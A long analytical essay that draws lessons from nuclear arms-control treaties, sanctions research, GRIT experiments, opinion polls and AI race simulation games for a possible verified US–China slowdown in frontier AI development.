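The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Ronald Reagan had proposed a ban in November 1981, when the Soviet Union had hundreds of such missiles in place and the new American ones had not yet arrived in Europe. Soviet leaders saw no reason to give up deployed missiles in exchange for planned ones. The American missiles began to arrive in late 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. Negotiations restarted in 1985, and in February 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped insisting that any deal also restrict Reagan's missile defence research. He and Reagan signed the treaty that December, six years after the first proposal.

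By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. Inspectors counted the missiles at the start, watched them being destroyed and could visit declared sites at short notice. For 13 years, American inspectors lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived outside a plant at Magna, Utah.

Paul Nitze, a senior American negotiator, told the Senate in 1988 that verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit of the violation. By this standard, a few hidden missiles were tolerable, since they would not change the balance between arsenals of thousands. The response window in Gan's model of an AI pause is based on the same idea.

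But detecting a violation in time helps a government only if it has a response ready. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and later deployed the missile. The United States protested for five years before leaving the treaty in August 2019. American officials later dated the missile's flight tests to the late 2000s, after inspections had ended in 2001 as the treaty provided.

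START, the treaty on long-range weapons, took longer still. Reagan proposed deep cuts in May 1982, and the two countries signed in July 1991. The treaty limited each side to 6,000 warheads, under its own counting rules, on 1,600 missiles and bombers, and it allowed 12 kinds of inspection. It was in force from December 1994 to December 2009. Its successor, New START, took a year to negotiate, partly because the negotiators could build on the old rules. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed up to 18 inspections a year.

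### The Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 agreement with Iran is the closest precedent for limiting a technology that also has civilian uses. Enriched uranium can fuel a power station or, at a higher concentration, a bomb. Britain, France and Germany persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment in October 2003, but Iran resumed it in 2006. For years afterwards the United States and its partners demanded that Iran stop all enrichment, and by 2013 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The deal became possible after sanctions had cut Iran's oil income, Iranians had elected a president who promised to get the sanctions lifted, and the United States had accepted that some enrichment would continue.

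Iran agreed to cut its installed centrifuges to about 6,100, to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% (a bomb needs about 90%), and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. The negotiators chose these limits to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to at least a year for the first ten years of the deal. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency monitored the declared sites continuously. If they wanted to see an undeclared site and Iran objected, a commission could settle the matter within 24 days, well short of the one-year breakout time.

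The agency repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. President Trump still withdrew on 8 May 2018, complaining that the limits would expire and that the deal left out Iran's missiles and its conduct in the region. Iran began exceeding the limits a year later. They had taken almost 12 years of on-and-off negotiation to agree and had held for three and a half years. By early 2023 American officials put Iran's breakout time at under two weeks. Although inspections had given the United States confidence in Iran's conduct, they could not protect Iran against a new American president withdrawing from the deal.

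### Nuclear limits at the end of 2026

No treaty now limits the American and Russian strategic arsenals. Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to respect the limits. The treaty expired in February 2026. Trump turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing its central limits while the two countries negotiated a replacement (Arms Control Association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, 2026). His administration wanted a deal that included China.

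Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. But they agreed no limits, and by December no negotiations were under way. Trump told Reuters that it was hard for a country with 4,000 weapons to give up half, according to Cyprus Mail's *Trump dampens hopes of nuclear arms deal with Russia and China* (2026).

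China's position resembles the Soviet Union's in 1967. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have over 5,000 each. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that China wants both countries to make large cuts before it accepts any limit. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that China might accept New START's ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which it is unlikely to reach anyway. Such a limit would therefore be easy to sign but would change little, and the article warns that it could prove unstable without formal verification.

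### Does checking make limits possible?

| Agreement | From first request to signature | Main means of checking | How long the limits lasted | How they ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Never signed | International ownership | – | – |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 7 months | Counting ships | Almost 15 years | Japan gave notice |
| ABM Treaty | 5 years 5 months | Satellites | 30 years | The United States gave notice |
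| INF Treaty | 6 years | Resident and visiting inspectors until 2001 | 31 years, with Russian violations near the end | The United States withdrew |
| START | 9 years | Satellites and inspectors | 15 years | Expired |
| New START | 1 year | Satellites, and inspectors until 2020 | 15 years | Expired |
| Iran nuclear deal | Almost 12 years | Continuous monitoring | 3½ years | The United States withdrew, then Iran exceeded the limits |

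Supporters of arms control say verification makes restraint possible, because a government that wants to stop can't do so safely until it can see what its rival is doing. Sceptics reply that states verify only the limits they already want.

The sceptics have a good deal of evidence. Alongside the ABM Treaty, Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed a five-year freeze on missile launchers. It left both countries free to put several independently aimed warheads on each missile (MIRV), a technology in which the United States was ahead. An American briefing note, *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), says the deal would interrupt Soviet programmes without affecting American ones. The available copy comes from a private website, but Pulcini's *The 1972 Moscow Summit* also finds that the narrow scope helped the talks succeed.

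MIRVs also support the other explanation, though, since a satellite can count silos but not the warheads inside a missile. The talks of 1970 make it hard to separate the two explanations. The United States proposed a MIRV ban with on-site inspection, which Moscow was sure to reject. The Soviet Union proposed banning production but allowing flight tests, which Washington could not have checked. A government that doesn't want a limit can ask for too much verification or offer too little, and the dispute will look technical to outsiders.

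Better evidence that verification matters comes from limits that both sides wanted but could not agree on. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union settled for the Partial Test Ban Treaty because they could not agree how many inspections a year a ban on underground tests would need. The Senate later approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5, but it is hard to imagine it doing so if Soviet compliance had rested on Gorbachev's word.

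In these cases, verification seems to have let willing governments accept a wider range of limits. Better verification never won over a government that was determined to have the weapon, and Baruch's offer to Stalin is the clearest example. It also never kept a government in an agreement it had come to dislike. None of these agreements ended because one party cheated in secret and overtook the other. Japan and the United States left openly, and Russia's violation of the INF Treaty gave it no decisive advantage. The agreements were more vulnerable to an election or a change of strategy than to the secret breakouts that models of a monitored pause concentrate on.

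The trailing countries also did not agree to stay behind without getting something in return. Japan accepted a lower naval ratio in exchange for security in the western Pacific, Iran accepted tight limits in exchange for sanctions relief, and the Soviet Union waited until it was nearly equal before agreeing to limits.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Like nuclear arms control, an AI slowdown would involve a few powerful states, a trailing state wary of being locked into second place, and large installations that satellites can find. Most of the differences between the two make an AI slowdown harder to achieve.

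Each of the treaties limited something that inspectors or satellites could count. For AI, the nearest equivalents are chips and data centres. Better algorithms would let a developer get more out of each chip under such a limit, much as MIRVs let countries put more warheads on each missile in the 1970s. Destruction is also harder to prove for AI, because a developer that deletes a model in front of witnesses may have another copy, while inspectors could confirm that a missile was gone by watching it being crushed.

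**Civilian use.** Economies don't depend on battleships or medium-range missiles, so governments could give them up with little effect on civilian life. Atomic energy has civilian uses, which is why Baruch proposed international ownership. The Iran deal could use a simpler limit because uranium's enrichment level can be measured and roughly separates fuel from weapons material. The margin is smaller than the percentages suggest, since enriching uranium to 3.67% takes well over half the work of reaching 90%. Nobody has found a comparable measure for AI, and training compute is only a rough substitute.

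Private ownership of AI developers is not in itself an obstacle to an agreement. The plant at Magna belonged to a private company, which tolerated Soviet inspectors at its gate because the American government bought its missiles. AI developers have many customers and investors besides the government, so a government that promised restraint would have to order them to forgo income and would face their lobbying. But it might find companies easier to restrain than its own armed forces, which blocked or weakened several of the agreements described above.

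Soviet land-based missiles increased by about half while negotiators worked on the 1972 agreements. At the rate in Gan's model, compute would grow about 1,800-fold in the five years and five months that the ABM Treaty took, so rules written at the start of such a negotiation would be useless by the end.

Waiting until the follower has caught up, as the Soviet Union had before the ABM Treaty, poses a further problem. Near-equality made that treaty politically possible, and the treaty was safe because neither side could gain much from a few hidden weapons. A small lead in AI might be worth far more. In Gan's model, a follower that has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind needs only 4.4 months to catch up with a halted leader, instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A rival may therefore be most willing to sign when its cheating would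 be hardest to respond to.

Governments have sometimes agreed a temporary freeze first when negotiations were slow. In November 2013 Iran accepted an interim deal that stopped most of the growth in its enrichment programme and gave inspectors daily access to its main enrichment sites, in return for limited sanctions relief. The deal took about three months of intensive, mostly secret talks after Iran's new president took office, and it gave negotiators 20 months to finish the full agreement. Johnson tried something similar in 1967 by holding back American missile defences, but he got nothing in return and soon gave up.

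## Statistical studies of states asked to stop

People remember the negotiations over battleships and Iranian centrifuges because they produced results. Estimating how often requests to stop succeed requires counting every occasion on which a rival might have stopped, including those on which nothing happened. Political scientists do this by listing every country in every year of some period, or every friendly and hostile act between governments. They then compare what followed pressure or restraint with what happened without it.

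The data sets contain less information than their size suggests, because most of the observations are of countries that never intended to build nuclear weapons. A worldwide study covering 50 years has thousands of observations, one for each country in each year, but only about 20 countries have ever seriously tried to build the weapons.

### Does restraint draw restraint?

In *Three-Way Street* (1990), Goldstein and Freeman looked for reciprocity in 40 years of relations between the United States, the Soviet Union and China. They used event data, which researchers compile from news reports by scoring how friendly or hostile each government's acts towards the others were. A trade agreement, for example, counts as friendly and a threat as hostile. The total for each period shows how friendly one government was to another.

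A government that was friendly last month will probably be friendly this month whatever its rival does, so the difficulty is telling a response from a habit. The usual solution is to forecast a government's behaviour from its own past, and then see whether adding the rival's past behaviour improves the forecast. In its simplest form,

A(t) = aA(t − 1) + bR(t − 1) + error,

where A is the government's friendliness to its rival in month t, R is the rival's friendliness to it, a measures habit and b measures reciprocity. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.2 (both invented), a single friendly act worth 10 points raises the other side's score by 2 points the next month, by 1.2 the month after, and by 5 in total. Goldstein and Freeman's version had equations for all three countries, so that Soviet behaviour towards the United States could also depend on what either of them had just done to China.

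According to a review of the field, *Reciprocity in International Studies* (Crescenzi, Best and Kwon 2010), Goldstein and Freeman found that friendly acts among the United States, the Soviet Union and China tended to bring friendly responses. None of the three governments became more cooperative after hostile treatment. Ties with the third country also mattered, since relations between the Soviet Union and China worsened as each grew closer to the United States. Goldstein and Freeman concluded that the great powers had learned to cooperate and would not return to major hostility, a forecast that now looks wrong.

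Other researchers disagree about how much governments reciprocate. Of thirteen earlier studies of the same powers, roughly a third found reciprocity in general, a third found it only in some cases and a third found none. Sheen Rajmaira and Michael Ward (1990) analysed the same three powers and found no short-term reciprocity. They argued that each relationship has a normal level of friendliness, and that governments drift back to it after a crisis or a gesture. Goldstein himself later wrote that American and Chinese responses to each other were weak and that habits were strong. He argued that even a partial response can sustain cooperation if both governments care enough about the future. That is less reassuring in a race that might end soon. In the Middle East, he and three colleagues found reciprocity between several pairs of enemies, but not enough to produce lasting cooperation.

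Even where the forecast improves, the rival's act may not have caused the response. Two governments preparing for a summit will both make friendly gestures, and if one goes first, the other will seem to be responding to it. Event data also omit what governments keep secret, and they put speeches and troop withdrawals on the same scale. Evidence that friendly acts bring friendly responses therefore does not establish that slowing a weapons programme leads a rival to slow its own.

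The evidence on arms themselves is less encouraging. In 1939 the mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson proposed a model in which each state sets its arms partly in response to the other's, so that under some conditions a cut by one side could lead both to disarm. Crescenzi and colleagues report that such models have had little empirical support. A 1981 study by Thomas Cusack and Ward of military spending by the United States, the Soviet Union and China was among those that found no reciprocity. Military budgets are a closer parallel to frontier training than diplomatic gestures are, and they seem to depend less on what the rival has just done.

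### Why sanctions look useless

A second group of studies covers governments that wanted another country's nuclear programme stopped. Nicholas Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb* (2018) counts 22 cases in which sanctions, such as cuts in aid or trade, were imposed on a programme that was already running. Matthew Fuhrmann reports in Saunders, Coe and colleagues' *Roundtable XI-9* (2019) that the sanctions succeeded in three, or 14%. Even if the 22 cases were independent, that result would be consistent with a success rate anywhere between about 3% and 35%. The rate also depends on how individual cases are judged. Fuhrmann names four countries that backed down, although Iran perhaps did so only temporarily, and counting all four as successes would raise the rate to 18%.

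Miller thinks the low rate is misleading, because the countries most afraid of sanctions never start a programme. To see how large the error could be, suppose that 40 countries would build a bomb if nobody objected, and that 30 of them rely on a powerful protector that threatens to cut off any country that starts.

- 28 of the 30 believe the threat and never start.
- The other two start anyway, and stop when the protector imposes sanctions.
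- The ten countries without a protector build their bombs regardless.

A researcher who looked only at cases where sanctions were imposed would find two successes in 12, a rate of 17%. But the threat of sanctions has prevented or stopped 30 programmes out of 40, or 75%. Social scientists call this a selection effect, in which the recorded cases differ from the unrecorded ones in a way that is related to the outcome.

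*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) uses a worldwide sample from 1950 to 2000 to test whether the threat of sanctions deterred countries from starting nuclear weapons programmes. From the late 1970s, laws passed by Congress made the United States much more likely to punish a country for seeking a bomb. Miller finds that countries dependent on American trade, aid or troops then became less likely to start programmes, as would be expected if the threat worked. According to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile, nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have done so since. In his doctoral thesis, Miller (2014) attributes the decline largely to the threat of sanctions.

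The timing is good evidence, because if dependent countries had merely felt too safe to want a bomb, they should have been as reluctant before the laws as after them. But other things changed in the same years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had come into force in 1970, and in the mid-1970s the main exporters of nuclear technology formed a group to restrict sales. Miller's result holds when he controls for treaty membership, though Fuhrmann suspects it may still partly reflect the treaty's influence. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer in Saunders and colleagues, says it is difficult to separate the effect of American policy from that of the restrictions on supply.

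### South Korea, Taiwan and Pakistan

South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions from the country. He arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium for a bomb from used reactor fuel. American officials told him that going ahead would endanger the whole relationship, including the protection provided by the roughly 40,000 remaining American troops and the financing of a power reactor. South Korea cancelled the purchase in January 1976.

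Taiwan yielded to similar pressure in 1976 and 1977 but later resumed some of the work in secret. The United States learned of this from a senior nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA and who left for the United States in January 1988. Washington then made Taiwan shut down the reactor that could have supplied its plutonium. Taiwan agreed both times because it depended on the United States.

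Both countries had started their programmes before the American laws of the late 1970s and, according to Miller, did not expect sanctions, so the threat gave them a new reason to reconsider. A country that starts a programme knowing the penalty has already decided that the bomb is worth it.

Pakistan began its programme in 1972, after losing a war to India. The United States imposed sanctions in the late 1970s, and American pressure helped persuade France to withdraw from a contract for a plutonium plant. Pakistan turned to enriching uranium instead. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help to supply the Afghan resistance, so it resumed aid on a large scale while the nuclear work continued. By the time the United States cut the aid off again in 1990, Pakistan could build a bomb, and it tested several in 1998.

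Pakistan badly wanted the bomb and had other friends, including China. It also became useful to the United States, which made a US threat to abandon it hard to believe. A state that asks a rival to slow its AI programme may also find it hard to make believable threats if it needs something else from that rival.

### Rewards, protectors and air strikes

Miller also argues that rewards are less effective than sanctions. Andrew Coe, another contributor to Saunders and colleagues, disputes this on theoretical grounds. He argues that a reward should also work if it is credible and large enough, because it makes giving up a bomb more attractive, just as a sanction makes pursuing one less attractive. In his view, offers to France and Pakistan failed because both expected the benefits whether or not they stopped.

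Rupal Mehta's *Delaying Doomsday* (2020), which combines statistics with case histories, is more favourable to rewards. She argues that countries are most likely to give up nuclear programmes when the United States offers rewards while military force remains possible. Selection could exaggerate the benefit of rewards, since governments prefer to make generous offers to countries that already seem willing to deal.

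In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), Gene Gerzhoy argues that a protector can make an ally give up its nuclear ambitions by threatening to withdraw protection. His evidence is a detailed history of West Germany, which relied on American troops to deter a Soviet attack. A single case cannot show how often such threats succeed, but this one helps show how dependence affects an ally's choice, because West Germany had to weigh getting the bomb against losing the troops that defended it.

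CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, stresses that for a threat of sanctions to work, a country must believe it can avoid them by holding back. It says the United States has damaged that belief through its conduct towards Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya. Libya, for example, gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and eight years later American and allied aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader.

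Governments have also bombed nuclear programmes. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. It finds that states attack when they feel highly threatened by the prospect of the other country getting the bomb, and that neither the risk of retaliation nor international condemnation seems to deter them. The study measures only the decision to attack, so it doesn't show whether attacks stop programmes.

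An attack can also make matters worse. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 led Saddam Hussein to begin a secret weapons programme. *The Right Tool* (Petrovics, 2021), a study of rewards and coercion between 1945 and 2012, therefore examines unintended risks as well as successes. A success rate that counts every failure as "no change" would miss such cases.

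### Do treaty members hold back because of the treaty?

More than 190 countries have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and only North Korea has withdrawn. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* adds that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

Selection can produce such a record even if the treaty does nothing. Take 100 countries, of which 40 want a bomb and 60 do not, and suppose that all 40 will build one regardless. Of the 60 uninterested countries, 57 sign the treaty because it costs them nothing. Three of the 40 interested ones also sign, as cover. The results would then be:

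| | Countries | Building a bomb | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 60 | 3 | 5% |
| Non-members | 40 | 37 | 93% |

Non-members would be more than 18 times as likely as members to build a bomb, even though the treaty had not changed any country's decision. If researchers could see which countries wanted a bomb, the treaty's apparent effect would disappear, because all 40 of those countries would be building one, whether or not they were members.

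In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to compare members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) with similar non-members. They estimated how likely each country was to join in a given year, then paired members with non-members that had similar estimates and were alike on other measures. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, their main result was that a non-member had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for a member, so membership appears to cut the risk by about five-sixths. Of 13 earlier studies, six had found less proliferation among members and seven had found mixed results or no clear relationship.

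The pairing is only as good as the available measures of a government's desire for a bomb, and a government that wants one has good reason to hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge this problem and calculate that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their finding, but nobody can measure those differences. CSIS calls the study the most credible statistical answer so far but suggests the question may be impossible to settle, because no one will ever assign countries to the treaty at random. Researchers are also unsure when many secret programmes began and ended, and there are so few programmes that reclassifying a handful can change a result.

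A government with no interest in a bomb can sign the treaty, and a later government that does want one is then still subject to inspection. Expelling the inspectors would reveal its plans and invite sanctions or an attack. The treaty may well therefore restrain some states in a way that a simple division between willing and unwilling members leaves out. An agreement made while restraint requires little sacrifice could bind AI developers in the same way, provided that somebody was actually inspecting them by the time the sacrifice became large.

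### Asking an equal

None of these studies counts the event that matters most for AI, a request to a near equal to slow a programme already under way:

| Study | Sample | Outcome | Main finding | Chief weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and Freeman | 40 years of acts between three great powers | Friendliness of later acts | Friendliness tends to bring friendliness | Both sides may be responding to something else |
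| Miller, worldwide study | Countries, 1950–2000 | Starting a weapons programme | Dependent countries held back after the late 1970s | Other controls tightened at about the same time |
| Miller, imposed sanctions | 22 cases | Stopping a programme | 3 successes | Leaves out countries that never started |
| Fuhrmann and Kreps | Attacks carried out or considered, 1941–2000 | Decision to attack | States attack when they feel highly threatened | Does not measure whether the programme stopped |
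| Fuhrmann and Lupu | Matched members and non-members | Pursuing weapons in a given year | 1.14% for members, 6.65% for non-members | Cannot observe who wanted a bomb |

The countries that gave way to the United States, such as South Korea and Taiwan, mostly needed it for their defence, whereas China does not. The United States has some economic power over China through its control of advanced chips, but it already restricts their export, so threatening to do so would add little pressure. Lifting the restrictions could serve as a reward if Beijing believed that Washington would lift them in return for a slowdown and would otherwise keep them.

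Miller's hidden successes are also countries that never started a programme. The United States and China both already have large AI programmes, so the more relevant figure is the three in 22 for programmes already running, though that comes mainly from cases of a strong state pressing a weaker one. Deterrence might still apply to a step neither country has yet taken, such as handing all of its AI research over to AI systems.

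The limited evidence on states of equal strength weighs against using threats. Russell Leng found, as summarized by Crescenzi and colleagues, that during the Cold War the Soviet Union was more likely to respond in kind to peaceful American actions than to threats. Between states of similar military strength, a government that did badly in one crisis tended to be more coercive in the next. An American threat that failed to slow China might therefore leave the two countries further from an agreement. A friendly step looks safer, but studies of reciprocity suggest that the United States would probably get back less than it gives.

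The nuclear record includes a bargain between equals, but its purpose was to restrain other countries. Coe says that he and Jane Vaynman found that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to stop the spread of the bomb. If each had let its allies have one, neither would have gained much of an advantage, and both would have lost influence over those allies. An American committee had recognized in the 1960s that the United States could not stop the spread without Soviet help. This precedent suggests that Washington and Beijing might find it easier to agree to keep other countries from training frontier models than to slow down themselves. South Korea and Taiwan had no one else to turn to for protection, and a country that wanted to train frontier models would be in a similar position if neither power would sell it the chips.

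## Experiments, surveys and simulation exercises

Experiments can compare what players do when asked for restraint with what they do when not asked, in otherwise identical games, whereas the historical record can't show what a rival would have done if nobody had asked. Psychologists began running such experiments in the 1960s, partly to test another psychologist's plan for ending the nuclear arms race.

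### Osgood's plan

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), Charles Osgood proposed graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side takes a series of small conciliatory steps on its own and hopes to start an arms race in reverse. The main rules are:

1. No step may endanger the asker's ability to defend itself or retaliate.
2. The asker announces each step in advance, as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension.
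3. The announcement invites the rival to respond, without insisting on a particular response.
4. The asker takes the step on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything.
5. The rival can check that the step has happened.
6. The steps vary in kind and continue for some time, even if the rival ignores the first few.
7. If the rival responds in kind, the next steps are larger. If it takes advantage, the asker retaliates just enough to restore the earlier balance and then tries again.

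The Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today* explains that each step to reduce tensions has to be small and reversible enough to be safe but large enough to convince the rival that something has changed. Kennedy's 1963 halt to atmospheric tests is the standard example, although he gave up little by it. An AI developer may struggle to find a suitable step. Nobody outside the company would notice a one-week delay to a training run, but a company that halted for six months could lose its position.

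A developer that follows GRIT keeps taking friendly steps for a while even if its rival doesn't respond, whereas one that plays tit for tat stops after the first unanswered step. Suppose each step shortens the developer's lead by one month. Against a rival that never responds, a developer loses one month with tit for tat and four months if it follows GRIT and tries four times. But GRIT can end the accidental feuds that sometimes trap two players of tit for tat.

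Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes something similar for a single AI company. The company would announce that it had stopped frontier training, move staff to safety research and products, and resume if others did not pause in response. Unlike Osgood's plan, this one starts with a very large step. Irving argues that a conditional offer would not necessarily be easier for a company to make, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its competitors. But a company that paused first would need much the same evidence to decide whether to resume.

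### Laboratory tests

Marc Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick ran an early test of GRIT in *Inducing Trust* (1968). Students played an arms-race version of the prisoner's dilemma in which they could gradually convert missiles into factories. Some played each other, while the rest unknowingly played against a script that either matched the student's last move or went slightly further towards disarmament. In some games the student also received an honest announcement of the script's next move. Both scripts drew more cooperation than real opponents did, and the conciliatory one worked best with announcements. Because matching also worked, the result supports responding to a rival's moves in general as much as it does GRIT.

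Svenn Lindskold reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1978 and found support for most of Osgood's rules, largely from experiments that tested one or two of them at a time. He then tested several together. In Lindskold's *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction* (1979), 96 people each played three blocks of rounds against a simulated opponent:

| Block | Control group's opponent | GRIT group's opponent |
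|---|---|---|
| First | Cooperated half the time | Cooperated half the time |
| Second | Cooperated half the time | Announced and carried out conciliatory moves, with some retaliation |
| Third | Always cooperated | Always cooperated |

The GRIT group cooperated more in the second block and also in the third, when both groups faced identical behaviour. The earlier announcements and moves had therefore changed how people responded to later restraint. The difference also appeared among people who chose second in each round and could exploit an opponent that had already cooperated, which is the position of a rival that sees a developer pause first. But the GRIT opponent differed from the control in its messages, concessions and retaliation, so the experiment can't show how much the announcements added.

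In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), the economists Cooper, DeJong and colleagues separately tested the effect of talk by having students play an assurance game. Each player could take a safe 800 points, or try for 1,000 and get nothing if the other chose safety, so the risk was worth taking only for a player at least 80% confident in the other. Without messages, pairs almost never reached the better outcome once they had some experience of the game. They reached it 53% of the time when one player could announce an intention, and 91% of the time when both could. Farrell and Rabin's suspicion that talk would help players in a stag hunt was right, at least in the laboratory. A public appeal to a silent rival is one-way communication, which was less effective in the experiment than announcements by both sides.

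David Sally's *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (1995), which pooled experiments from 1958 to 1992, found that discussion raised cooperation by about 40 percentage points, even though theory predicts that talk should have no effect in these dilemmas. Many of the players talked face to face, and people are often reluctant to break a promise to someone they have just met. An official who answers to a government may be less reluctant to break one.

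The experiments also give some support to Osgood's advice to retaliate. In one, people cooperated more with an opponent's first promises if it had earlier matched their penalties than if it had responded with different amounts. The advantage soon faded, probably because the opponent let people exploit its promises without punishment. An opponent that had never retaliated did not do significantly worse. Santa Barbara (1972) studied pairs of real people instead of scripted opponents and found that those who reached high cooperation combined cooperative signals with firmness. That thesis sorted the pairs by the outcome of their games, so it can't rule out that cooperative people found it easy to combine the two.

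### Would citizens accept restraint?

A government can slow down more easily if its voters accept it, and American voters seem willing. In an October 2026 poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause, also found 64% support for an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe, though neither question mentioned what China would do.

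Support for stricter AI rules persists when the question does mention China. In an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research, reported in Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. But in the firm's March 2025 survey, most voters also wanted to keep that lead and slow China's progress. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found similar views in a September 2026 survey of 2,051 adults, who wanted AI development to slow down but also wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China. These views are compatible if both countries slow down and the United States stays ahead, but a trailing country is likely to refuse that kind of deal.

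Many Americans may also think that the United States has no lead to lose. In a June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 31% of men said China was more advanced in AI and 18% said the United States was. Among women, 41% said China and 7% said the United States. Someone who believes China is already ahead sees less to lose in accepting rules that might let China take the lead.

Nobody appears to have published a survey experiment testing whether support for slowing AI depends on China slowing down too, or on whether inspectors could check. The University of Maryland found that 74% of Americans, after hearing arguments on both sides, favoured a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons with an international agency to enforce it. Since everyone was asked about a treaty with enforcement, the result doesn't show how much the agency added to support. It might have added a lot, because America's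 New Majority Project, a partisan pollster, found that 74% of respondents did not trust China's Communist Party to comply with limits on AI.

Studies of climate policy are better designed. Bechtel and Scheve (2013) found in *Mass Support for Global Climate Agreements Depends on Institutional Design* that people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred agreements that more countries joined and that included a small penalty for missing targets. But Tingley and Tomz (2014) found in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* that most people's views on what their own country should spend did not depend on what other countries did. Together, the findings suggest that people can prefer a wide agreement without insisting on one before their country acts. This may not hold when the other country is a military rival, since cutting emissions alone does not expose a country to attack.

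Comparable evidence from China is scarcer. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,036 in China and 2,012 in the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. To show how much each feature affects people's choices, the proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether government or companies took charge, and whether regulation was national or international.

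Across the seven countries, respondents chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. This preference was clear in the United States. In China it was in the same direction but too weak to distinguish reliably from chance. International regulation appealed least to people in these two countries, whose agreement matters most. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference, whereas people in the other five countries preferred international regulation.

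Other surveys also suggest that the Chinese public is less worried about AI. Lawfare cites a KPMG survey in which 69% of respondents in China said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% in the United States. The Jamestown Foundation's *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI* covered 1,028 students at Peking and Tsinghua universities. Their support for a pause was lower than the 51% to 61% in two American polls, according to the survey's write-up on the Effective Altruism Forum. These students do not represent the Chinese public, although some of them will probably help govern the country. Public opinion also constrains Beijing less directly than it constrains Washington.

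GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an older American experiment in which people who read about the risks of an arms race became more supportive of cooperating with China. A government that asks a rival to slow down could therefore build public support for cooperation by explaining the danger to its own citizens, even if the rival ignores the request.

### Playing out the race

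In the tabletop exercise Intelligence Rising, players make decisions during an AI race, whereas surveys record what people say they would accept. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, the teams choose policies and allocate their research effort, and they may keep either secret. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024, mostly with 8 to 12 players.

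Teams agreed to slow down, or to build the most advanced AI jointly, in only a few games. The facilitator could then ask each team in secret whether it would comply. The more work the teams had put into verification, the harder the facilitator made it to cheat. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated.

Agreements failed in several ways:

- Companies signed promises to put safety first and continued the forbidden research in secret.
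- Elections in the game replaced an American president, and the new one abandoned the previous strategy. Changes from a Democrat to a Republican were usually the most disruptive.
- Governments that negotiated in the last turns ran out of time, and their hasty deals often collapsed into cyberattacks or military conflict.

The best prospects came from recognizing the problem early, building trust over several simulated years and then signing a treaty with rigorous verification.

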